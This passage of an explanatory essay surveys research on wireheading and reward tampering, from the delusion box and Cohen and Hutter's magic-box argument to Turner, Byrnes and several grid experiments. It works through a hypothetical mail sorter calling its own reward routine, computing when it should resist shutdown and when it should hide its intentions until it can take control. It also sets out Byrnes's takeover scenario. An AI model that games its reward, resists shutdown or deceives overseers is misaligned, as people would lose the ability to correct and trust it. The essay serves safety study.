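A sorter that earns a point every tenth step has an r̄ of 0.1, so it should try to use the delusion box once it is about 53 percent sure that the box exists. An agent that already averages 0.9 would need to be 91 percent sure. These thresholds are too high, because they assume that the sorter would earn the full reward in a world without a box. If it would average 0.1 by filing mail whether or not there is a box, and would get nothing from a futile attempt to use one, it should try as soon as P passes 10 percent.

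The goal-seeking agent gets a one-time utility of 1 when its observations match a goal, and each step of delay halves its value. The agent uses the box if it can fake the right observations faster than it can bring them about. If reaching the real goal takes 20 steps and faking it takes 5, the agent should try the box even if it thinks the chance that the box will work is only 1 in 2¹⁵, or about 1 in 33,000.

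The prediction-seeking agent gets a point whenever it correctly predicts its next observation. The real world is hard to predict, so the agent has the box output something simple and repetitive.

Ring and Orseau expect only the knowledge-seeking agent to avoid constant use of the box. This agent tries to rule out as many possible worlds as it can, and it can't learn anything about the inner environment from output that it wrote itself. They conclude that this kind of agent may be the best basis for a general AI.

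A knowledge-seeking agent has no particular reason to do what people want, such as sorting mail, unless doing so happens to be informative. Its good behaviour also depends on how its designers measure knowledge. *AIXIjs* tested three versions in a small grid where one tile gave rewards at random. Two sought unpredictable observations and stayed on the random tile indefinitely once they found it. The third, which sought information about how the world works, kept exploring.

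Ring and Orseau present their results as "statements" backed by "arguments", not as theorems, but the argument about the reward learner is hard to dispute within their model. The model assumes that such a box may exist and that the agent has explored enough to find its probability. How a real agent would come to give the box a high probability is a separate problem.

### A tile worth 10¹⁶

*AIXIjs* includes a small working example. Its grid has an ordinary tile that dispenses reward and a blue tile that alters the agent's sensors. The agent approximates AIXI by considering a limited set of possible grids instead of every program, and it plans six steps ahead by sampling possible futures.

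At first the agent explored normally, looking for the dispenser. When it got within six steps of the blue tile, it abandoned the search and went straight to the tile. From then on, every action gave it a reward of about 10¹⁶, and it did no more useful work.

The demonstration clearly shows what a planner does when all five premises hold, but it was designed as an illustration. The agent turned towards the tile before it had ever stood on it, so its model of the grid presumably already included what the tile does. It didn't have to discover that rewards come from sensors or that it could alter them. Because it planned only six steps ahead, the agent behaved just like one in a grid without the tile until the tile was close enough to appear in its plans.

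### Learning where reward comes from

An agent that isn't told what produces its reward might learn that reward comes from filing mail and never think of the reward as separate from the filing. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) argue in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* that a sufficiently advanced agent would make that distinction. When people send a reward to show that they are satisfied with the world, the agent may conclude that sending the reward satisfied them, and "no observation can refute that".

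In an article for The Conversation, Cohen and Hutter explain this with a thought experiment. A magic box displays a number between 0 and 1 showing how good the world is. An agent sees the box through a camera, and its reward is whatever number the camera sees. All its past rewards have matched both the number on the box and the number that reached the camera, so it can't tell from them which of the two it should try to raise.

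The agent can test whether its reward matches the number on the box or the number the camera sees by holding a piece of paper with a different number in front of the camera. It then receives the number on the paper as its reward, which contradicts the theory that rewards match the box and fits the theory that they match the camera. From then on, the agent works to control what the camera sees.

The experiment can only have one result, because the agent learns about its reward from the reward it receives. Suppose the designers catch the agent with the paper and set its reward to 0, perhaps to teach it that the paper is worthless. The 0 it received still fits the theory that its reward is whatever number arrives, so the agent learns to keep the designers from changing the number.

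The mail sorter faces the same ambiguity. "A point for every correctly filed batch" and "a point whenever `reward_routine` runs" predict identical rewards as long as the system works as intended, so even ten thousand batches can't show which is right. The sorter can test them by calling `reward_routine` itself without filing a batch. The call earns a point, which favours the second theory because only that theory predicts it.

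The magic box makes the problem easier than it would be in practice, because it always measures accurately how good the world is. In the podcast interview *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents* (Hear This Idea), Cohen says the set-up deliberately assumes away the difficulty of that measurement. The agent goes wrong even with a perfect measure, because the number still has to travel from the box to the agent, and the agent can tamper with it on the way.

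Asked why designers couldn't just tell the agent to make the world better, Cohen replies that nobody knows how to turn that instruction into a program that selects actions accordingly. Designers can sometimes avoid the problem by giving the agent a complete model of its world. AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, receives the rules in advance, so it doesn't have to learn what counts as a win. But nobody can write down the rules of the real world for an agent that has to work in it.

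The argument rests on several assumptions about the agent, and Cohen and Hutter acknowledge that they may start to feel like a lot. One is that the agent does not begin with a strong conviction about which theory of its reward is right. This could easily be false for an agent in a narrow setting. A program that has seen only chess positions can explain its rewards with the theory that the world is a chessboard and winning is rewarded. The rival theory has to describe a planet, a computer and a memory cell that records the result of each game. If that takes 100 more bits to write down, an agent that weighs theories as AIXI does gives it 2¹⁰⁰ times less weight. Both theories predict the same rewards during normal play, so that experience never changes their relative weight.

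This objection is weaker for an agent that does useful work in the real world. A sorter with a command line already needs to know that there is a computer, that it holds programs and that commands run them. Knowing that one of those programs awards its points requires very little additional knowledge.

Another assumption is that a rational agent would test both theories if it could do so without risking much reward. A test with a piece of paper risks almost none, but a test that might get the sorter switched off could lose it all its future reward. An agent that cares only about the next few steps would also have less time to benefit from what it learned. Cohen and colleagues accept that such short-sightedness might avoid the problem. They also discuss risk aversion, imitation of people and other designs, and explain their biggest concerns about each.

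For the argument to hold, the agent must also keep learning while it works. If its designers fix its model of the world before they put it to use, it can hold up the paper and receive the number without drawing any conclusion. Fixing the model would offer some protection, but an agent that can't learn while it works would be much less useful for many jobs. It also wouldn't help if the agent had already worked out during training where its reward comes from.

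These objections limit which agents the argument applies to, but they don't show a mistake in it. An agent with broad knowledge of the real world, a long horizon and the ability to run tests easily would probably reach the conclusion that Cohen and colleagues describe, if it was trying to maximise reward.

### What the agent does once it has succeeded

An agent with a constant supply of reward might do nothing but collect it. Tomasik (2014) gives the example of a light-seeking robot that ends up pressed against a lightbulb, and argues that simple learners that stumble on a similar source of reward would generally get stuck and accomplish little of importance. The *AIXIjs* agent behaved in much the same way after it reached its tile. If every agent did this, self-stimulation would inconvenience the owner but harm no one else. It might even serve as a safety device, since an AI that became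 clever enough to cause trouble would first disable itself.

But the robot can't anticipate losing its light, and nothing in the *AIXIjs* grid could take the agent's reward away. An agent that maximises its return over time has to consider how long the reward will last. If someone might unplug the agent, preventing that raises its return.

In the second half of their paper, Ring and Orseau let the environment rewrite the agent's code. They introduced a survival agent, whose utility is 1 when its code is still the original and 0 otherwise, and compared it with a reinforcement-learning agent that has a delusion box. In their simplified case, the environment can change the agent's code only by replacing it with a "simpleton" that always sets the box to output 0. An optimal reward maximiser always sets the box to output 1, so it gets a reward of 1 exactly when its code is intact, which is also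 when the survival agent's utility is 1. The two agents have the same utility at every step, so they choose the same actions.

The result depends on Ring and Orseau's assumption that the true observations, including the true reward, still reach the agent alongside the fake reward, so it can watch for threats while it collects the maximum. The goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents have to replace what they see, which leaves them blind to danger. Ring and Orseau suggest that the goal-seeking agent might first make itself safe by hiding, removing threats or negotiating. Calling `reward_routine` wouldn't blind the mail sorter, so the sorter is closer to the agent that can still watch for threats.

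An agent that tries to survive could be very timid rather than aggressive. Ring and Orseau describe an environment that deletes such an agent's program for one step whenever it takes a particular action. After enough deletions, the agent never takes that action again, even if the action later becomes harmless.

Cohen and Hutter expect a much worse outcome, in which the agent competes with people for all the usable energy on Earth and leaves them none to live on. They argue that the agent would never stop trying to make it more likely that its camera records a 1 forever, and that it could always use more energy to protect the camera from asteroids, cosmic rays or people. Their conclusion also assumes that an agent could gain that much power and that a sufficiently advanced one would beat humans in a direct contest.

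Whether the agent becomes inert or defends its reward depends partly on whether there is a limit to the reward. A limit on each step's reward doesn't settle the matter. The sorter can never get more than 1 point per step, but it can get that point for longer. A limit on the total is different, and *Satisfied, Not Solving* gives an example in which the agent's reward comes from relieving three needs. Each need starts at 0.5, and the agent's "drive" D is the sum of their squares, which is 0.75 at the start. Its reward at each step is the amount by which D falls. Over an episode of T steps, everything but the first and last values cancels:

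(D₀ − D₁) + (D₁ − D₂) + … + (D_T₋₁ − D_T) = D₀ − D_T

D can't fall below 0, so the total can't exceed 0.75, however often the agent presses a button that resets its needs. Fetching a key, opening a door and reaching a goal earns a separate reward of up to 1. The paper's author checked 200 layouts of this task and found that on every one some way of reaching the goal earned more than 0.75 in total. The best plans he found pressed the button once or twice and then went on to the goal. In a smaller version of the task, pressing the button added no more than 0.048 to the best possible return, and a charge of slightly more than 0.035 per press was enough to make an optimal agent stop. (Most of the agents he trained with the button failed the task anyway, which seems to have more to do with how they learned than with what the reward favoured.)

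The optimal agent still has a reason to do the task under the limit only because the button adds nothing to the separate reward for reaching the goal. If the sorter's calls and filing counted towards a single total with a limit of 1,000, it could make a thousand calls and would then gain nothing by filing mail. If it were certain that its total would stay at 1,000, it would also gain nothing by defending itself.

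Even when the sorter appears to have all the reward it can get, it may keep acting because it might not be certain that the counter recorded the reward. Suppose it sees a one-in-a-million chance that the counter is faulty and has recorded nothing. Checking the counter, and fixing it if necessary, would then add a thousandth of a point to its expected return. No other action would add anything, so a strict maximiser would check, and then perhaps check its own memory of checking. A small penalty for each action would stop this, since even 0.01 points would be ten times the expected gain.

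The same reasoning supports Cohen and Hutter's claim that the agent would never stop seeking more protection, but only when extra protection sacrifices little or no expected reward. Protection may take time away from collecting reward, and an attack on the people who run the agent could fail. How much risk the agent should take depends on how far ahead it plans.

Suppose the sorter is calling `reward_routine` at every step and faces a 1 in 10,000 chance per step that someone permanently switches it off. It could try to remove that threat. If it succeeds, it is safe for ever, and if it fails, the engineers switch it off at once. With γ at 0.99, not trying is worth 99.0 and safety is worth 100, so the sorter should try only if it is more than 99 percent sure of success. With γ at 0.9999 and everything else unchanged, not trying is worth about 5,000 and safety is worth 10,000, so it needs only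 a slightly better than even chance of success. A sorter that looks only six steps ahead, like the agent in the grid, wouldn't react to a shutdown it expected at step seven.

An agent with a short horizon can still have reason to defend itself. Ring and Orseau's agent programs the box and acts in the world at the same step, so it can defend itself without giving up any reward. If a defence takes away no reward and carries no risk, even the sorter with γ at 0.99 gains by it. A short horizon only rules out giving up a lot of reward now for safety much later.

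What an agent does also depends on what it is able to do. A sorter that can only move letters and run a few commands can't fortify anything, so it would look inert even if fortifying would increase its expected reward. This makes present systems poor evidence about what a much more capable agent would do. Cohen and Hutter's conclusion also doesn't follow from the magic box alone, because an agent that would cover the camera might still be unable to win a contest with everyone who wanted it uncovered.

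An agent with a long horizon and poor odds of success could also wait. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* argues that the possibility of tampering later would give an agent strong reasons to preserve itself and deceive people now. It could get so much more reward after taking control that, until then, it might pursue reward only to avoid suspicion. This assumes that the agent sums its rewards over all future time. With a discount factor γ of 0.99, a point a thousand steps away counts for about 1/23,000 of a point now, so the sorter would take what it could get today. With a much longer horizon, it might leave `reward_routine` alone for years and file the mail well, because its engineers would otherwise replace it.

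## How a trial-and-error learner comes to reward itself, or does not

A sorter that waits years for a better chance must already predict reward and choose actions to get it. Training doesn't have to produce such an agent. REINFORCE would adjust the sorter the same way even if the program didn't represent points at all. After enough batches, the sorter files letters correctly because past updates left it with settings that send each one to the right tray.

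Training on reward hasn't made this sorter want reward, but it can still end up calling `reward_routine` all day. A few calls during training are enough, whatever prompted them, because each one produces reward and the updates then make further calls more likely.

### One call among a hundred actions

Consider a simple learner with 100 possible actions at every step. One of them does the task and earns 0.1, which is what the sorter averages if a batch takes ten steps. Another runs the reward routine and earns 1. The other 98 earn nothing. The learner keeps an estimate of what each action pays. On 90 percent of steps it takes the action with the highest estimate, and on the other 10 percent it picks at random from all 100. It then moves the estimate for that action a tenth of the way towards the reward it received:

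new estimate = old estimate + 0.1 × (reward − old estimate)

Suppose the learner already has the right estimate for the task, 0.1, and an estimate of 0 for the call, which it has never tried. If two estimates tie, it stays with the action it already favoured.

At each step, the learner has a 0.1 × 1/100, or 1 in 1,000, chance of trying the call, so the first call comes after about 1,000 steps on average. That call raises its estimate from 0 to 0.1, which only equals the estimate for the task. A second call, on average another 1,000 steps later, raises it to 0.19. The call now has the highest estimate, so the learner chooses it whenever it isn't exploring, and each repetition raises the estimate further, to 0.27, then 0.34, and past 0.9 by the 22nd call.

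It did so without predicting anything beyond the next reward and without any idea of what the call does. It would have behaved in the same way if the call had been a faster method of sorting mail. It would also stop if the calls stopped paying. Each unpaid call would take a tenth off the estimate, and after about 22 of them the task would be the favourite again. (Olds's first rat gave up after about seven.)

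Whether a learner makes the call in a short run depends a good deal on luck. About 90 percent of such learners won't have made it in their first 100 steps, and about 37 percent won't have made it in their first 1,000. Cutting random exploration from 10 percent to 1 percent would raise the average wait to 10,000 steps.

Now suppose that running the routine takes ten exact actions in a row, and that the first nine give no reward. A learner that acted entirely at random would get all ten right with a probability of 1 in 100¹⁰, or 1 in 10²⁰. At a billion attempts a second, that would take about 3,000 years on average. The learner above explores on only a tenth of its steps, so its chance is nearer 1 in 10³⁰. In practice it never finds the routine, however much reward the calls would give.

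A weak learner is therefore likely to reward itself only where access is very easy, and there it may do so quickly. Making access difficult is much less effective against a capable learner, because it doesn't search at random. If a program has learned to write working commands and has an even chance of choosing the right action at each of the ten steps, it completes the sequence once in 1,024 attempts on average. A program that can read the code doesn't need to guess. But a program that can find the routine may still have no tendency to run it.

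### Turner's argument

Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, argued in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) that a learner that has never triggered its own reward will not necessarily try to. He calls an agent a reward optimizer if it gets a lot of reward and reliably chooses reward without the task over the task without reward. One of his examples is an agent that chooses the reward for eating pizza over the pizza itself. The definition concerns only the agent's choices, so an agent can meet it without representing reward internally. The hundred-action learner meets it only after it has locked in.

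Turner imagines a person who trains an AI to put trash in a can by pressing a button each time it succeeds. Each press strengthens whatever in the program led to the trash going in, such as a rule that moves the arm towards anything that looks like trash. He suggests calling the button a "cognition-updater", to get rid of the suggestion that reward is a treat. Suppose the AI later learns, correctly, what the button does. No press has ever strengthened a tendency to go for the button, because the AI has never gone for it. Its new knowledge is just another fact about the room. (Turner also thinks the AI would have a reason to avoid the button, but that depends on what it has come to care about.)

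One objection draws on textbook proofs that certain learning methods eventually reach the policy with the highest return. If calling the routine has the highest return, such a method should learn to call it. Turner replies that these proofs assume very thorough exploration, and that an AI that tried every action at least once in the real world would quickly kill itself. The hundred-action learner finds the call because it does explore that thoroughly. When the call takes ten steps, the proof may still hold for a learner that runs forever, but nobody will run it for long enough.

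Turner argues that training need not produce agents that aim at the score, even though it keeps whatever scores well, because it selects just as strongly for agents that pursue anything that always accompanies reward. If the goal in a maze is the only red object, an agent that heads for red objects scores as well as one that heads for reward. Similarly, evolution selected for passing on genes, yet people mostly care about other things.

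This shows that training doesn't have to produce reward optimizers, but not that they are rare. If filed mail and points always arrive together, the rewards alone can't determine which one the sorter ends up aiming at. That must depend on something else, such as which is easier for the sorter to represent.

Turner accepts that an AI which happens to hit the button early in training will become more likely to hit it again. He advises keeping the button away from the AI until it can predict how a press would affect it. He doesn't dispute the hundred-action example, but he disagrees with people who expect the same result from an agent that hasn't hit the button by chance early in training.

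### The replies, and a button on the wall

Turner's argument is narrower than its title suggests. In a note added in September 2023, he limits it to model-free policy-gradient methods, such as REINFORCE, which adjust a policy directly and don't build a model of the world to plan with. According to *When is reward ever the optimization target*, the essayist Gwern objected that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms. Gwern is clearly right about an agent that searches possible futures for the one with the most predicted reward. Turner agrees that AIXI would pursue reward, though he doubts that training will produce anything like AIXI. He suspects that whether an agent pursues reward depends on how much of its decision comes from searching when it acts.

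Turner has also withdrawn one of his arguments, that a program early in training has no thoughts about reward for updates to strengthen. Language models do have such thoughts, because they are trained on text about reward before anyone starts to reward them. An update could then strengthen "do whatever scores well" along with "file the letters".

In *Reward button alignment*, Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of brain-like AI, describes how a planning agent could come to want its reward button pressed. The agent has a model of the world and a learned value function, which rates the situations it imagines. It follows the plan with the best rating, and reward corrects the ratings afterwards. The programmers connect the reward to a physical button on a wall, give the agent a video feed of it, and press it a few times. Because a press comes immediately before each reward, the value function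 learns to rate presses highly, and the agent starts to make plans that end in a press.

Byrnes sets several conditions. The agent must already understand the world fairly well, and any other rewards, such as one for curiosity, must be weaker than the button's or switched off. The agent must also experience some presses, because telling it about the button isn't enough, just as hearing about a drug doesn't make a person addicted to it. A few presses are enough, just as a person who has eaten one delicious meal at a restaurant can plan a return visit, including the booking and the bus route, without thousands of practice runs.

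Byrnes and Turner agree that an agent has to experience reward before reward can change what it pursues, but they differ on what that experience has to include. In Turner's example, updates strengthen tendencies the agent has already acted on, and it has never acted on a tendency to press the button. Byrnes's agent rates outcomes, so it can come to value an outcome that only people have caused, and then look for its own way to cause it. The engineers make the first button presses, so the agent doesn't have to discover the button by chance.

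The mail sorter could be in the same position. Suppose it can see a screen that prints "reward: 1" each time `reward_routine` credits a batch. If the sorter plans in the way Byrnes describes, it may come to rate that line highly and then notice that a command would also produce it. Finding the ten steps, which the random learner failed to do, would then be an ordinary planning problem.

Such an agent wants the button to be pressed, the visible event that comes before the reward, not the reward number itself. While people control the button, they could use it to get the agent to work. But Byrnes calls this a terrible plan, because he expects a powerful enough agent to seize the button and, if it can, wipe out humanity to stop anyone from interfering. He is less sure what it would do after that. It might force people to keep pressing the button, build a robot to press it, or build more buttons.

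A reader objected that people with addictions often want to stop wanting the drug, so a clever agent might try to remove its attachment to the button. Byrnes replied that people have many other drives that compete with the drug, and that his set-up removes those drives first. This answers the objection for the agent he describes, but not for one that already values other things when it first encounters the button. Nobody has built such a brain-like agent, so the argument relies on how one would probably learn and on comparisons with human addiction.

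### After training ends

A call to `reward_routine` can shape the sorter only while the sorter is still learning. Engineers usually turn off a program's learning before they put it to use, which for the sorter means removing the line that calls `update_policy`. The routine might still add to `total`, but the policy would no longer change. *Steve Byrnes's Shortform* makes this point about AI models that cheat on users' tasks. In deployment there is no reinforcement learning reward, apart from minor exceptions such as users' ratings. The cheating could be a habit that reward strengthened during training, or it could come from a more general ruthlessness that training produced without ever rewarding a cheat.

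If the engineers froze the hundred-action learner's settings before its second call, it would stay with its task. It might still make the call at random now and then, but doing so could not make another call more likely. If they froze the settings after the learner had locked in, it would go on making calls indefinitely. It could no longer give up after 22 unrewarded calls, because it could not learn that the calls had stopped bringing reward.

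A planner with fixed settings might likewise keep choosing the calls because its old model predicts reward from them. If a company scored records of its program's work and trained on them, a trick that earned no reward at the time could still earn it months later.

### A television and a drug

Experiments with simple learners show how they respond when reward is easy to get without doing the task. In one design, curiosity is the reward. The agent tries to predict what it will see next, and its reward is

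r = −log p(what it sees next)

where p is the probability it gave to what then appeared. Something it fully expected earns nothing, and a surprise earns a lot. In principle, this drives the agent away from places it already knows.

In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) trained agents on curiosity alone in 54 simulated environments, 48 of them Atari games. The agents never received the game's score as a reward, yet one version scored higher than random play in 75 percent of the Atari games. An agent that died went back to the start of the game, which it could predict well and which therefore earned it little curiosity reward, so it tended to stay alive.

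Burda and colleagues then put a television in a maze and gave the agent an action that changed the channel. If each press picks one of eight channels at random, even a perfect predictor can give each channel only a 1 in 8 chance, so every press earns log₂ 8 = 3 bits of surprise, however often the agent presses. (The experiments measured surprise by the squared error of the prediction, which has the same weakness.) The agent earns almost nothing from a corridor it has already learned. They warn that an agent with such a source of randomness "can reward itself without making any actual progress". The television drastically slowed learning, although the agents sometimes still found the goal. OpenAI's *Reinforcement learning with prediction-based rewards* compares an agent in this trap to a gambler at a slot machine.

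The television is more like the boat circling in its lagoon than a call to `reward_routine`, because each new channel really is a surprise and the rule rewards surprises. A better rule can therefore help. The earliest proposal, from Schmidhuber in 1991, was to reward the agent when its prediction errors shrink over time. Pure noise then earns nothing, because it never becomes easier to predict. Another approach has the agent predict only the features of a scene that its own actions can affect. *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) notes that this fails when the agent has the remote control, because its actions then affect the screen.

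In the same year as the television experiment, Behzadan, Yampolskiy and Munir tried to produce addiction in an agent playing the video game *Snake* (*Emergence of Addictive Behaviors in Reinforcement Learning Agents*). The player steers a snake around a grid to eat seeds. Each seed lengthens the snake, and the game ends if the snake hits a wall or its own tail. They added a "drug" seed that was worth *k* times as many points as a normal one but lengthened the snake by *u* cells instead of one, which made the rest of the game harder.

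Like the hundred-action learner, this learner kept a table of estimates, but its estimates included later rewards as well as the next one. The researchers repeated the training 20 times for each setting. Agents in the two games with rewarding drug seeds scored lower than agents in a game where the drug seed gave no points or length. They also ate slightly more drug seeds than healthy ones, but the difference was not significant. Behzadan and colleagues suggest that the agents may have settled on a mediocre policy that more exploration would have improved.

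This is weak evidence of addiction. The lower scores could come from the longer snake, which makes the game harder for any player. The paper also derives a condition meant to guarantee addiction, (*k* − 1)/γ > *n*² − L₀, where *n* is the width of the grid and L₀ is the snake's starting length. It claims that its strongest setting, *k* = 6, meets this condition. But with the paper's values of γ = 0.9, *n* = 8 and L₀ = 4, the left side is about 5.6 and the right side is 60, so the condition is not met. The agents also didn't tamper with anything, since the game's designers put the drug seed on the board and set its value.

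### Needs that the agent can reset

A better test would have a known best policy, so that researchers could tell whether a learner was following its reward or failing to learn from it. *Satisfied, Not Solving*, a preprint by Chase Metoyer of Northeastern University, comes close. In it, agents can press a button to reset their three needs.

In the main task, the agent has 640 steps to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal on a small grid. It sees only a 7 × 7 patch of the grid. One need falls a little whenever the agent sees a new view, another falls when it picks something up, and the third falls when it opens or closes the door. All three grow by 1/160 or 1/40 per step. The last of the agent's seven actions normally does nothing, but in the test runs it is the reset. Although the reset takes only one action, it is more like the photograph in front of the scanner than a direct call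 to `reward_routine`, because it changes the reward function's input.

Metoyer trained the agents with PPO, a widely used successor to REINFORCE that limits how much each update can change the policy. Each run lasted two million steps. He ran every setting with and without normalisation, which rescales the results in each batch to a standard size before the update.

| Growth of needs per step | Normalisation | Solved without the reset | Solved with the reset |
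|---|---|---|---|
| 1/160 | on | 20 of 20 | 1 of 20 |
| 1/160 | off | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| 1/40 | on | 11 of 20 | 1 of 20 |
| 1/40 | off | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |

In total, 71 of 80 runs solved the task without the reset and 2 of 80 with it. In a second task, with a locked door and a ball to fetch, 20 of 20 runs succeeded without the reset and 0 of 20 with it. The needs helped as long as the agent couldn't reset them. With normalisation on, agents that received only the task reward solved the main task in 11 of 20 runs. Adding slowly growing needs raised that to 20, and adding the reset as well cut it to 1.

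The reward did not favour this failure. The needs can pay at most 0.75 in an episode, and Metoyer's proof shows that this limit also holds for discounted returns:

(D₀ − D₁) + γ(D₁ − D₂) + γ²(D₂ − D₃) + … = D₀ − (1 − γ)(D₁ + γD₂ + …) − γᵀ⁻¹D_T

Here D is again the agent's drive, T is the number of steps, and the bracket on the right stops at D_T₋₁. D is never negative and γ is at most 1, so the terms after D₀ on the right can't raise the total above D₀ = 0.75. An episode that ends without reaching the goal is therefore worth at most 0.75. The best plans press once or twice and still reach the goal, and they were worth at least 1.46 on every layout he checked. The trained agents earned about 0.7.

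The agents ended up acting close to randomly rather than pressing the reset compulsively. They spent between 6 and 27 percent of their steps on the reset, depending on the setting, compared with the 14 percent expected from choosing randomly among seven actions. They usually picked up the key but opened the door in only about one episode in six. In 79 of the 80 runs, the agent reached the goal at least once, typically within the first 30,000 steps. It later failed in 77 of those runs, and had begun to learn the route before losing it in only seven of them.

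Metoyer suggests an explanation that he has not tested. An agent that acts at random presses the reset about 91 times in a full episode, which should keep its needs low and earn it most of the 0.75. It would then have little more to gain from its needs by behaving better, and the frequent small rewards for pressing may drown out the rare reward for reaching the goal. The hundred-action learner found something better than its task and stuck to it, but this learner never reached a good policy, and easy reward seems to have removed the pressure to find one.

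Some runs without the reset also went wrong. In the setting where only 11 of 20 agents solved the task, the other nine repeatedly dropped the key and picked it up again, because each pick-up relieved a need. This didn't produce a net gain in reward either. When Metoyer replayed agents that had learned the same habit in a setting where needs grew faster, they lost more than 1.2 points an episode from the needs reward, because the other two needs stayed close to their maximum.

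The study is a single-author preprint on two small grid tasks, with one learning method and essentially one configuration. It didn't vary the setting that encourages PPO to keep exploring, which is a serious gap because the main result is a set of near-random policies. Metoyer calculated the best returns after the experiments, for an agent that can see the whole grid. He registered his predictions in advance, although he recorded the dates himself, and he reports that 9 of his 23 hypotheses failed. The difference between 71 and 2 is too large to be chance, but it may not hold for other learners.

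One of the failed predictions concerned a charge for each press of the reset. Metoyer tested this with slowly growing needs and normalisation on:

| Charge per press | Solved | Share of steps spent pressing |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 of 20 | 6.1% |
| 0.01 | 3 of 20 | 4.3% |
| 0.1 | 20 of 20 | 1.0% |
| 1 | 20 of 20 | 0% |

He had expected only about 3 of 20 runs to succeed with a penalty of 0.1 per press, but all 20 did, though they learned more slowly than agents that had no reset. In a simplified version of the task, the best policy stops pressing once the penalty passes about 0.011. At 0.01, the trained agents still pressed about 27 times an episode, which reduced their reward by 0.27 and left most of the 0.75. Pressing that often at 0.1 would have reduced it by 2.7, which may be why the habit disappeared.

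The penalty was easy to apply because the reset was always the same action. The mail sorter could reach `reward_routine` through many different commands, so its engineers would have to recognise each one to penalise it.

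## Why an agent that cares about outcomes would decline

Engineers wouldn't have to penalise every route to `reward_routine` if the sorter had no use for the points. Suppose it plans ahead and wants letters in the right trays. It predicts that a day spent calling the routine would produce a large point total and a heap of unsorted mail. Since it doesn't care about the total, it keeps sorting.

The main objection to the idea that intelligent agents naturally end up rewarding themselves is that an agent that cares about outcomes would decline to do so. This objection usually starts from the work of the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), he uses "drives" to mean tendencies that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will have unless something explicitly counteracts them. One is to express their goals as a utility function, which assigns each outcome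 a number for how desirable it is. Self-Aware Systems' *The Basic AI Drives* (2009), a talk on the same subject, gives the example of a chess program that also has to play checkers, and so must decide how much weight to give each game. Omohundro argues that almost all systems will protect their utility functions from modification, and will protect whatever measures their utility from corruption. He allows for a few exceptional systems that would want to modify their utility functions.

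An agent is more likely to reach a goal if its future self still pursues it. A person who badly wants to finish a novel would refuse a pill that made them content to leave it unfinished, however pleasant that would feel. Tomasik applies this reasoning to wireheading and suggests that an agent may be smart enough to see that faking its reward would satisfy its goals less well, judged by its current beliefs and values. He calls the argument speculative and says that experience with real AI systems may prove it wrong.

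Protecting the function and protecting the measurement turn out to need different arguments.

### Editing the function

Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) formalized the claim about the function in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*. In their model, each action affects the world and also sets the utility function, or the whole policy, that the agent will use at the next step. They deliberately overstate what a real program could do by letting the agent make any such change at any time.

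Their example is a chess program that types its moves into a text interface. A bug lets it type a command that replaces its utility function with "return 1", which gives the top score to every position, won or lost.

Whether the program uses the bug depends on how it adds up the future. Call the situations it expects s₁, s₂, s₃ and so on. Let u₀ be the function it holds now, and u₁, u₂, u₃ the functions it will have when those situations arrive. It could score each situation with the function installed at the time:

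u₁(s₁) + γu₂(s₂) + γ²u₃(s₃) + …

Or it could score them all with the function it holds now:

u₀(s₁) + γu₀(s₂) + γ²u₀(s₃) + …

Everitt, Filan and colleagues call an agent that uses the first sum "hedonistic". They prove that always choosing "return 1" is an optimal policy for it, since this gives the top score at every step. Two other agents use the second sum but predict their own behaviour differently. The "ignorant" agent assumes it will keep its current policy whatever it edits, while the "realistic" agent predicts how it would act after the edit.

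If the sorter has γ at 0.99 and takes ten steps to complete a batch, filing is worth about 9.55, as before, because its function gives 1 on a step that completes a correct batch and 0 on the others. This example assumes that the edit takes no time and that the edited sorter, which would get the full score whatever it did, stops filing.

| Agent | Value of editing | Value of leaving the function alone |
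|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 100 | 9.55 |
| Ignorant | 9.55 | 9.55 |
| Realistic | 0 | 9.55 |

The new function gives 1 at every step, for a total of 100. The present function scores the same future 0, because the letters never leave the heap. The hedonistic sorter therefore makes the edit and the realistic one declines. The ignorant sorter wrongly expects to keep filing afterwards, so it sees no difference and might make the edit or decline. The main risk with such an agent is that it will damage itself by accident.

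The paper proves that if the realistic agent's first policy is optimal, any policy it switches to will act equally well by the original function in every situation it actually reaches. The agent may still rewrite itself to run faster. Everitt, Filan and colleagues concede that its good performance is "nearly tautological", since the agent maximises the quantity they use to measure performance. The results about the other two agents are more informative. The hedonistic agent still makes the edit even if it correctly predicts what it will do afterwards, and the ignorant agent isn't protected by judging outcomes with its present function. An agent needs both to predict its later behaviour and to judge the results by its present function. That covers far fewer systems than Omohundro's "almost all systems", and the paper classes agents built on ordinary reinforcement learning as hedonistic.

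### The same function with a false picture

A footnote to the chess example reveals a large gap in the theorem. It covers changes to the utility function, but not changes to the chessboard program that make it report wins that never happened. The chess program's utility function is just the reward in the latest message from the interface. A realistic agent would protect that function and then, if it could, make the interface send a 1 at every step, because no future scores higher under its current function.

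Whether the agent declines depends on what its present function takes as input. If the sorter's function counts the points the system credits to it, scoring by the present function favours calling `reward_routine` exactly as much as before. If the function takes the image from the scanner, the calls don't raise the score, because they don't change the image.

Suppose the sorter can put a new photograph in front of the scanner at every step, and each one registers as a freshly filed batch. The sorter's current function then assigns that future a value of 100, so the sorter has no reason to edit anything.

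Omohundro's claim about measurement doesn't follow from his claim about the utility function. An agent will protect its scanner if its goal concerns the trays and it uses the scanner to keep track of them. But if its goal concerns the scan itself, showing the scanner a photograph of a filed rack works as well as filing the trays and is much quicker.

### Goals about the trays

In *Model-based Utility Functions*, Hibbard (2011) proposed defining an agent's goal over its model of the world instead of its observations. The agent first infers the model from its actions and observations, then computes utility from the model's state. Hibbard gives the example of his dogs, which are out of sight. He is confident that they are resting in the kitchen, and he judges them reasonably happy based on that belief. If he watches a film that evening, he will see things that aren't happening, but his opinion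 of the dogs will stay the same.

He works through two small cases. The simpler one amounts to a switch that takes a random position, on or off, every fourth step and otherwise stays as it is. The agent sees the switch on a display and gets 1 whenever it guesses the next position correctly. It can also take over the display and make it show anything. An agent that checked its guesses against the display would do so and score 1 every time. Hibbard's agent checks them against the switch as its model represents it. As long as it watches the real switch, it is right on the three predictable steps and half the time on the fourth:

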